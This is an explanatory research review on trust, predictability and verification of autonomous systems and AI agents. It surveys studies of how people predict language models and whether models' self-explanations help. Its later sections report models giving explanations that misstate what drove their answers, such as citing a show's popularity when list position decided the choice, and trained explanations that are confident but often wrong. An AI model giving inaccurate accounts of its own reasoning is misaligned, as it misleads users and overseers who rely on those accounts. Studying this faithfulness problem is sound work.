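# Can we trust and predict the decisions of autonomous systems?

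## What does it mean for a system to decide for itself, and when does it deserve trust?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions without a human approving each one. Driverless cars and delivery drones are familiar examples. AI agents are a newer kind that has no physical body. An AI agent is a language model (the sort of program behind chatbots) connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and it pursues a task over many steps. Systems like these now make decisions that people used to make. Anyone who hands over a decision will want to know whether the system will do harm, whether its choice can be predicted, and whether it will choose as a person in its place would have. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ for the same system.

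### Automatic or autonomous

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets colder than the set temperature. It does this without anyone's approval, but it does not choose what to do, because its designer fixed the response to every reading in advance. A self-driving car gets a destination and has to work out its speed, lane and following distance among vehicles and pedestrians its designers never saw. An AI agent told to settle a customer's complaint has to work out which records to open, what to ask the customer and whether to pay a refund.

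In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomous systems as those that people give a goal but that decide for themselves how to achieve it. They write for a working group of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and acknowledge that no definition of autonomy is universally accepted. They think there is some consensus on three features: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable.

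That last mark excludes a robot in an assembly plant, even one that works alone and intelligently, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions. Leahy and colleagues therefore class it as automated. They leave intelligence off their list because quite simple machines can behave in complicated ways in a complicated world. Whether a robot is autonomous therefore depends partly on where it operates, and the same robot may well count as autonomous in a family kitchen, even with its software unchanged.

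Autonomy also comes in degrees. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, trace the usual scales to aerospace and then to SAE, the automotive engineers' society. These scales run from human control to a system that makes all decisions itself. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the degree of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. It illustrates this with one agent and one request, to help a user understand the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, and varies only the user's role. Designers can therefore supervise a very capable agent closely or leave a weak one unsupervised. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that the field has no standard way to measure the degree of autonomy, so regulators risk applying identical rules to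 agents that follow a fixed workflow and agents that act independently.

Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, reported that SAE's standard for driving automation deprecates the word "autonomous" because it suggests something close to self-governance. That objection is fair when the word is used in that grand sense, but weaker when it means only that nobody approves each action, which implies nothing about free will. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), also uses the modest sense, referring to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

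### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the system that justify relying on it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) makes this distinction and criticizes researchers for often using the two words interchangeably, which hides the most important cases, where trust and trustworthiness don't match. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes both kinds of mismatch. People who trust a system too much use it where it isn't safe, like a driver who reads a book while a motorway assistant steers through a town, and people who trust it too little leave a good system unused. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness.

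The philosopher Annette Baier used the word "reliance" rather than "trust" for objects. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, but we don't feel betrayed if it collapses. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that reliance is too limited a concept for AI because people do attribute intent to it. The paper considers trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a car because of its advertising has unwarranted trust, even if the car turns out to be excellent. The test applies separately to each "contract", meaning a particular thing the user counts on the system to do, so a person can have warranted trust in a car's lane-keeping but none in its handling of roadworks.

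Definitions of trustworthiness disagree about whether it must be demonstrable. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. The international standards body ISO requires the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that people can demonstrate, verify and measure, according to Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A drone that would never crash, but whose safety nobody can demonstrate, meets the first definition and not ISO's. ISO's definition is the useful one for somebody who has to decide today whether to let the drone fly over a school, because safety that nobody can detect gives them no reason to allow the flight.

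### Safe, predictable, and in agreement with people

In this report, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Its predictability is how well a stated observer, with stated information, can say in advance what it will choose or where it will fail. Its agreement with human choice is how often it chooses what a reference human would have chosen, though deciding who that human should be is hard. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has a separate heading for predictability under trustworthiness, alongside reliability, robustness and controllability.

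Predictability, safety and human-like behaviour can each occur without the others. For example, a lift door that always closes after the same interval, even when somebody is standing in it, is perfectly predictable. But it is unsafe, and no human lift attendant would operate it that way.

A chess program, by contrast, is harmless but hard to predict. The worst its moves can do is lose a game, yet few opponents can tell which move is coming, and a strong program often passes over the move a person would have played. How predictable a system is also depends on who is predicting it. If the program involves no chance, an engineer with an exact copy can run it to find the next move, while the opponent at the board cannot.

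A system can also agree with human choices without being safe or predictable. Suppose that engineers train a driving program to copy one careless and erratic driver, who sometimes stops at an amber light and sometimes speeds up. A faithful copy would agree with that driver on nearly every choice, but it would be dangerous, and a passenger would have trouble predicting what it would do at the next junction.

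The chess program's opponent doesn't know which move the program will make, but does know that it will be legal. Similarly, we can be sure that every action a system might take is harmless without knowing which one it will take. Most attempts to guarantee safety aim for this kind of knowledge, and they would be hopeless if safety required predicting each decision.

### Why reliability is not enough

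Mousavi and colleagues belong to the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a £33 million group of linked research projects. They argue that calling older machinery "trustworthy" mostly meant that it worked reliably, but once a machine makes its own decisions, people also need to know that those decisions are for their benefit. Mousavi and colleagues call this property beneficiality, a term they take from a 2021 chapter by Raja Chatila and colleagues. Judging it means considering why the machine acts as well as what it does.

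Their example is the robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, which sets out to hurt people. Making such a robot more reliable makes it more dangerous. Reliability makes a machine more effective at whatever it is already trying to do, so it is desirable only once beneficiality is settled.

Besides the easy case of a film villain, Mousavi and colleagues point to real systems that polluted more than the law allows and concealed it. Such a system could pass any test of reliability because it consistently does what its makers intended, even though it works against the interests of the people who breathe the air.

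This example also exposes a gap in the argument. Mousavi and colleagues define trust as the belief that a system helps to achieve *the user's* goal, and a car that secretly pollutes may serve its driver very well while harming bystanders. "For our benefit" is undefined until somebody specifies who "we" are, and many systems could serve groups with opposed interests. An AI agent that handles refunds can safely and predictably serve the company by refusing every doubtful claim, or serve customers by paying them all.

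Intent has a fairly clear meaning for a program that stores its goals as an explicit list, because an engineer can read the list. A large neural network has no such list. Responsible Ai UK observes that people may judge other humans by intentions and results, but machines by results alone. Results seem enough for judging a machine with a fixed repertoire, but not one that will meet new situations. Its good results so far may come from a goal that happened to coincide with the users' goal in the situations they have seen. The reasons behind its choices bear on what happens when the two goals diverge. Mousavi and colleagues therefore seem right that those reasons matter, even if nobody can yet identify them in every kind of system.

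### Delegating to a system that may surprise us

The philosopher Danks (2017) argues in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* that making autonomous systems fully predictable would defeat part of their purpose. People use an autonomous system instead of an automatic one partly because it can act in unexpected but justified ways. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It won the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that was right but that, according to Danks, no human player would ever make.

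Danks then describes two bases for trust. The first is predictability. People trust a computer because they know what it will do, even if they don't know why. The second is an understanding of someone's reasons. His wife trusts him to drive because she knows the kinds of reasons he acts on, though she can't say exactly what he will do. Autonomy weakens the first kind of trust because it makes a system's behavior harder to predict. The second kind depends on people thinking roughly alike, and a self-driving car does not think like its passengers. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. The car might register only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Passengers who assumed the car reasoned as they do would wrongly expect it to slow down. As one solution, Danks suggests building cars whose workings resemble human psychology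 closely enough for people to interpret them, but that would require a massive change in how engineers develop them.

The dilemma is real but somewhat weaker than he suggests, because it assumes that predicting means naming the exact action. A passenger does not need to know which lane the car will take, only that it will stay off the pavement, and the car can meet that requirement while still choosing lanes freely. AlphaGo is also an unusually favourable example. The rules of Go limit every surprise to a legal move, and the final score shows whether the surprise was a good one. Traffic has no equivalent of either. The value of surprise is therefore a reason to stop asking to know every choice in advance, but we can still demand limits. Experiments can measure how well people predict such systems.

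### Why ordinary checking struggles

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification is what people need. Return to the lift door. If the specification says "close eight seconds after opening", a door that closes on somebody's arm after eight seconds passes verification. The mistake is in the specification, and only validation will find it. (Usage varies, and some workplaces treat the two words as synonyms.)

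Engineers can sometimes verify a system by proving logically that it satisfies its requirements. When the system is too complex for that, they prove the same of a simplified model or run a large number of tests in simulation. These methods work well for much conventional software and hardware, but autonomous systems create three problems for them.

Autonomous systems operate in open environments. A parcel drone over a city, for example, meets combinations of gusts and other aircraft that no test schedule includes. A proof about a model covers only what the model includes, and Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model unknown features of the world. The world also changes after the engineers finish their work, sometimes because of the system itself.

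Some parts of autonomous systems are learned. Engineers gauge how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by, for instance, measuring how much of the code the tests have run. But a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, and Responsible Ai UK states that traditional principles of software testing fail for complex networks. If the system keeps learning after release, it is no longer quite the system that engineers verified.

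The specifications are also unclear, which may be the hardest of the three problems to fix because more computing power doesn't help. People expect a human decision-maker to do what is "reasonable", and Leahy and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily turn this into requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues give examples from the UK Highway Code. A driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly but without cutting in, and the rule doesn't specify a distance in metres for a given speed or for rain. Drivers are also told not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, which depends on what the other driver was about to do. Learners pick up the meaning of such rules from an instructor who goes through special cases with them, but for software someone has to write the meaning down.

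Even a clear requirement can be impractical to verify directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Measuring that rate would mean letting unverified cars drive for a very long time. Engineers of conventional systems avoid this by working out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the whole system to meet the target. That method will have to change for systems that interpret what they sense and plan their own actions.

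The IEEE group's grand challenges follow from these problems. The group wants ways to write ethical, legal and social expectations as requirements that engineers can check. It also wants methods for reasoning across levels of description. For example, "stop ten feet from a pedestrian" involves sensor signals, a decision and brake movement, and engineers may be able to verify each of these without verifying the whole. The group also wants techniques for planning and diagnostic software, including the internal models that software uses, and evidence in forms that suit different readers, since a bystander and an insurer need different things from it.

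Much of the programme depends on what the group calls operating envelopes. The car industry already uses the term "operating domain" for the road, weather and time-of-day conditions that engineers design a system to handle, and the group would like to extend the idea to places such as private homes. A system would then need to detect that it has left its domain, or that its model of the domain was wrong from the start, and switch to some other acceptable behaviour, which someone must also specify and verify. The group even imagines systems that update their own verification as they change, and notes that someone would then have to verify the verifier.

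Leahy and colleagues say today's autonomous systems work in relatively narrow domains, and they want verification to be ready before systems with more decision-making power spread across many more. They leave validation and the verification of AI itself to others. AI agents add another difficulty, because an agent built on a general-purpose language model may handle invoices in the morning and work on software in the afternoon. Responsible Ai UK says this vast range of possible uses is why certification tied to a particular domain is so difficult for these models.

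## Can people predict what such a system will decide?

A loan officer who has watched a program decide several hundred applications will have some idea of how it will decide the next one. Simulatability is the accuracy with which an observer predicts a model's output before seeing it. Often the observer has only the system's past behaviour to go on, because the system gives no explanation of its choices, or none that anyone can check.

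### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose the program approves 90% of applications. Someone who knows only that can say "approve" every time and score 90%. A second observer scores 92%, which sounds like expertise. But the lazy guess left only ten points to gain, and she gained two of them, so she has closed one fifth of the remaining gap. In general:

gain over the base rate = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

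In this example, the gain is (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2. The gain is zero for the lazy guess, one for perfect prediction, and negative for an observer who is less accurate than the lazy guess.

Two observers with the same gain can still differ in how useful they are. The program refuses 100 of 1,000 applications. One observer correctly predicts 20 of the refusals, misses the other 80, and raises no false alarms. Another correctly predicts 60 and misses 40, but also predicts refusal for 40 applications that the program approves. Both make 80 errors and score 92%, but the second is much more useful to an adviser who wants to warn people likely to be refused.

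### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people predict where a system will fail. They introduce the human generalisation function, which describes how people judge how likely a model is to answer a question correctly after seeing it answer a different one.

To measure how people revise their predictions about a language model, researchers asked people recruited online how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects ranging from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates, from before and after people saw the model's answer.

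Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to pick out pairs likely to change people's beliefs, and used it to steer the survey towards them. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, against 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right, so people generalise in a regular way. BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one.

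People can generalise consistently from a system's past answers and still predict its next ones wrongly. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly work out a quantity in an economics problem became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. The model also correctly tracked players' positions in a football puzzle but failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording.

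A more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets every question right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics in general and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

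To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them against human beliefs as imitated by BERT. A belief *b*, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer correctly earns *b* points if it does and α(1 − *b*) points if it doesn't. Each model's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. The number α sets how heavily the score penalizes misplaced confidence. It corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

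At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the highest score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379.

That reversal appears in the table but is slight. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and the gap at 99% is about an eighth of the gap at 50%. The result also rests on imitated beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more solid finding, which applies to all eight models, is that the imitated person had misplaced confidence in the model on questions it got wrong. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on those questions, and a score near 0.38 means that the imitated person gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering them correctly. A user who insisted on 99% confidence would probably give the model few of those questions. The scores are therefore good evidence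 of misplaced confidence but weaker evidence that cautious people would be worse off with GPT-4.

### Easy for people, but not safe for the machine

If people could recognise the questions that a model never gets wrong, they could hand those over and check the rest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such questions in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They also surveyed people about how hard the items seemed, and used the answers to score each item from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it.

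For almost every family of models and type of task, the models made more mistakes on items that people found harder. But they were often unreliable even on easy items. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add fifty-digit numbers and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92". No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty on any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and the only clearly reliable results were GPT-4's on the easier science questions.

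People could roughly rank the questions by difficulty, but they could not find the level of difficulty below which they could stop checking answers, which they would need to know to decide what to delegate. Older models often produced no usable answer when a question was too hard for them, which was a useful warning sign. Newer models tended to give plausible but wrong answers instead.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and such examples can show that the failures still happen but not how often. The error rates from 2023 should not be applied to the models of 2026. How people form expectations will probably change more slowly, and most of the later experiments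 are about that.

### People expect the machine to choose as they would

Many decisions have no correct answer. How much of a sum to risk, for instance, depends on how the person feels about losing it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made nine such decisions for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, when told to decide for a busy user. They saw the exact instructions given to GPT-4o but none of its past choices, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its actual average choice.

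Five of the decisions are shown here, with average answers in tokens unless marked:

| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same gift, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
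| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Naming a number from 0 to 100, where the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In every row, the prediction is much nearer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues express this as a number that is 1 when the average prediction matches the model's choice and 0 when it matches the human average. For the simple gift, the prediction was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from the human one, which gives 1 − 17.3/21.7, or about 0.2. In the betting problem, people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less.

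The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because somebody with no idea at all would probably guess about 50 in both, and the human averages are also near 50. The simple gift is stronger evidence. A blind guess of 50 would have been almost exactly right there, and people did worse than that because they based their expectations on human behaviour.

People's predictions also followed their own tastes, so those who gave more themselves tended to predict that GPT-4o would give more. Some of this may be anchoring, since everyone made their own choices before predicting the model's. GPT-4o also had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and newer models may choose quite differently. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto later models, which seems right, because the habit depends on the person predicting.

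People who underestimate how far a model's choices differ from their own may delegate decisions they would make better themselves. A mathematical analysis by He and colleagues shows that improving the model can leave such a person worse off. While the difference is large, the person notices enough of it to keep making the decision. If the developers reduce it somewhat, the person may find it acceptable and hand over the decision, even though they would still do better without the model.

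### Agents in simple worlds

Predicting a series of actions is closer to the experience of working beside a robot. For *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks, and wrote ten scripts for agents to follow in it. Some scripts make the agent patrol, for example by moving left to the wall and then right to the other wall. Others give it a goal, such as finding a green block and carrying it to a corner.

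In a study by Jha and colleagues, people watched three earlier runs of an agent and the first 20 steps of a new run, then predicted its next five actions. There were six possible actions at each step, so random guesses would be right about one time in six. The study mainly tested a program that predicts agents' actions by writing short scripts to explain their behaviour. On the scripted agents, the program got about half of the actions right when forecasting several steps ahead, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. This suggests that people did well above chance but well short of perfect, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they and the program were equally accurate.

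In a further experiment, ten people acted out the same scripts and 25 others predicted their moves. The observers predicted better than the program when the behaviour had an obvious purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. The program did better with mechanical routines like "move up if possible, otherwise down". People seem to read movements as steps towards a goal, which works when the goal is recognisable. One exception was a clockwise patrol, which the observers also predicted better. The moves in this experiment were made by people rather than machines.

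A grid world is a nearly ideal setting for predicting decisions, because the observer can see the whole world and the script never changes. An AI agent handling refunds is harder to predict because it can choose from far more actions, and much of what affects its choice is in records the observer hasn't read.

Road users also have less time. A pedestrian at a crossing has a few seconds to judge an approaching car and has probably never seen that car before. Relying on the base rate is dangerous here. If driverless cars give way 95 times in 100, a pedestrian who always expects them to stop will be right 95% of the time and in danger the other 5%. None of these experiments put anyone in front of a moving vehicle, so they don't show how well drivers and pedestrians anticipate automated cars. They do suggest that a good test would concentrate on moments when the car and a human driver behave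 differently, as in Danks's example of the ball that rolls into the road. In other situations, an observer could predict the car well just by imagining a human at the wheel.

### Do people treat the machine as another person?

People probably make these mistakes because they expect machines to have the same patterns of skill as people. A pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions, because people usually learn to add fractions first. A language model may not acquire skills in the same order, so it could solve quadratic equations and still fail to add fractions.

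In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this explanation by giving 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT's successes were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid other participants to predict either a person's performance or ChatGPT's. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The participants thus wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder.

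The participants also judged ChatGPT as if it were a pupil, lowering their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants judged a predictive model less accurate when it erred on tasks labelled "easy".

If people base their expectations of machines on human beings, a machine that seems less human should mislead them less. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 decisions about whom to give a problem to, saw the result each time, and then settled on a final plan. When the AI had a name and typed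 out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% found the best plan. When the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best plan. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But this is the most persuasive evidence for the explanation, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the mistakes became less common.

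The explanation also implies that people should be better at predicting other people. In a second experiment, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict the average choices of other participants. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as people in the first experiment, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. Projection works when the target resembles the person predicting. Vafa and colleagues similarly found, in a small test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, that people's confidence matched the performance of other humans better than that of language models.

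Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. The answers were all equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have and others were bizarre. After seeing the bizarre ones, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

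Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty predicts where models fail, which seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding of no relation. The range of difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested additions of numbers with one to a hundred digits, and almost any solver will get worse over such a range. School mathematics covers a much narrower range, within which models and people can easily rank problems differently. Human difficulty is therefore a sensible first guide to model performance when problems differ greatly in difficulty, but a poor one when they differ only slightly. The participants may have partly understood this, since they relied on human difficulty only half as much for ChatGPT. Or they may just have been unsure, which would also make their estimates vary less with difficulty.

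### Does practice help?

The evidence so far suggests that people do not readily drop these borrowed expectations as they see more of a system. He et al. found that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than people with less. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, a third of those who encountered the humanlike AI still gave it everything after 60 rounds of feedback.

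Part of the reason is that people learn slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares people's changing estimates of an AI's accuracy with those that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would give. Over 3,430 updates on grammar, travel and image questions, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, a typical person would stop at about 65%. Earlier research found the same caution in other settings, so it isn't specific to machines. Because of this caution, a user may need many more examples than the evidence requires, and the developer may replace the model before the user has learned how accurate it is.

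A system's behaviour can follow a pattern even when people predict it poorly. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a fitted statistical model can predict language models' choices that it has not seen, though less accurately for weaker models in new settings. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from how people make their predictions.

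## Do explanations help people predict its decisions and catch its mistakes?

The observers in the last section mostly had to judge a system by its past behaviour. People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply with fluent reasons, but those reasons may not match what produced the answer. For example, a program that refuses a loan may cite the applicant's short time in her job when the decision was actually based on her postcode. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the actual decision process.

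An explanation could be useful even if it may not accurately reflect how the program made its decision. A loan officer who reads it might get better at predicting the program's next decision, or might notice that this refusal was a mistake. Researchers have tested both uses, and an explanation that helps with one does not necessarily help with the other.

### Predicting twice

The standard experiment has the observer make the same prediction twice:

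1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter changes the question. Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual.
3. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one.
4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The experimenter compares both predictions with the model's real answer to the changed question.

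Observers have to predict what the model will answer, even when they think that answer is wrong. This kind of predictability is called counterfactual simulatability. Observers predict once before seeing the explanation and once after, and the rise in accuracy measures how useful the explanation was.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran the experiment with yes/no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth changed each question in seven ways. For three, a language model wrote a related question. The other four were more controlled edits, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds", swapping a key word, adding background facts or reversing an assumption.

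In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven changed versions of each of 50 questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it, which closes about 5% of the gap to perfect prediction. Their average confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but a two-point gain in a sample this small is weak evidence for that.

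The results also varied with the type of change. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the changed question contained added facts, and fell slightly on questions written by GPT-3.5. When the change reversed an assumption, people scored 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that free or cheaper school lunches go to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed a lunch. Other explanations included a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the answer to the new question. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant mistakenly treated the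 comparison as evidence of how GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

Hong and Roth also used language models as observers. The weaker observer gained about 30 percentage points from step-by-step reasoning and 32 from explanations written after the answer. The stronger one gained about 15 from each, partly because it already predicted better without help. Explanations also made the observers less likely to predict that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

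These gains are far larger than the human ones, but they may not measure quite the same thing. The volunteers always had to guess, whereas the automated judges could abstain if the first answer seemed to give no basis for a prediction. Part of the judges' gain may come from abstaining less often after seeing the explanation. Their predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, which is poor agreement on yes/no questions. Results from automated judges are therefore weak evidence about what people would learn from the same explanations.

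### What a model's own explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on short descriptions of people. A model might read about a man in his forties with chest pain and normal blood pressure, decide whether he has heart disease, and explain its decision. For the changed version, they used another record from the same collection that differed in at most two details. This gave 7,000 pairs across seven collections. Five language models acted as observers.

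Mayne and colleagues report a normalised gain, which is like the earlier gain over the base rate but is measured from the observer's unaided accuracy. It ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The gains depended heavily on the subject: the average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes records and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

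Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that an outsider lacks. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

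The model's own explanation contains a little information that an outside observer lacks, but the borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This makes sense because an observer can learn which details matter from any competent explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease, so most of what they learn is about the disease rather than the particular model.

A second paper by Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same pattern in questions about short text passages. Step-by-step reasoning from Meta's Llama-3 raised an automated judge's accuracy at predicting Llama-3's answers by 24.0 points. The same reasoning also raised the judge's accuracy at predicting other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points.

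Despite the average gains, some explanations mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. A passenger who had relied on the stated principle would have expected the car to continue straight. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average measure like theirs may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

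### When the behaviour is strange

People are most likely to want an explanation when a system does something odd. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline for studying such cases, mainly in real conversations. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

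In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of possible results for a small piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused most of the errors, although they didn't affect what the code did.

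Five language models of varying strength then acted as observers, reading a conversation and predicting whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They were no more accurate when they also saw the original model's own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to explain themselves, using the pipeline's findings as examples. The trained explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

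Step-by-step reasoning written before an answer can also be wrong about what caused the answer. A model that had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, every time, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the investigators moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described a causal link between them. An observer needs that link to predict the effect of an edit.

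Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge. They trained two small models on the same evidence about one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. Mayne and colleagues found only a small advantage when they compared written explanations by much larger models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Why the results differ

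| Study | What the model did | Who predicted | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | Answered general-knowledge questions | 28 people | 2 points |
| Hong and Roth | The same | Two language models | About 30 points for the weak one, 15 for the strong one |
| Mayne and colleagues | Made yes/no decisions, mostly on short records | Five language models | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaved unexpectedly in open-ended conversations | Five language models | None without training |

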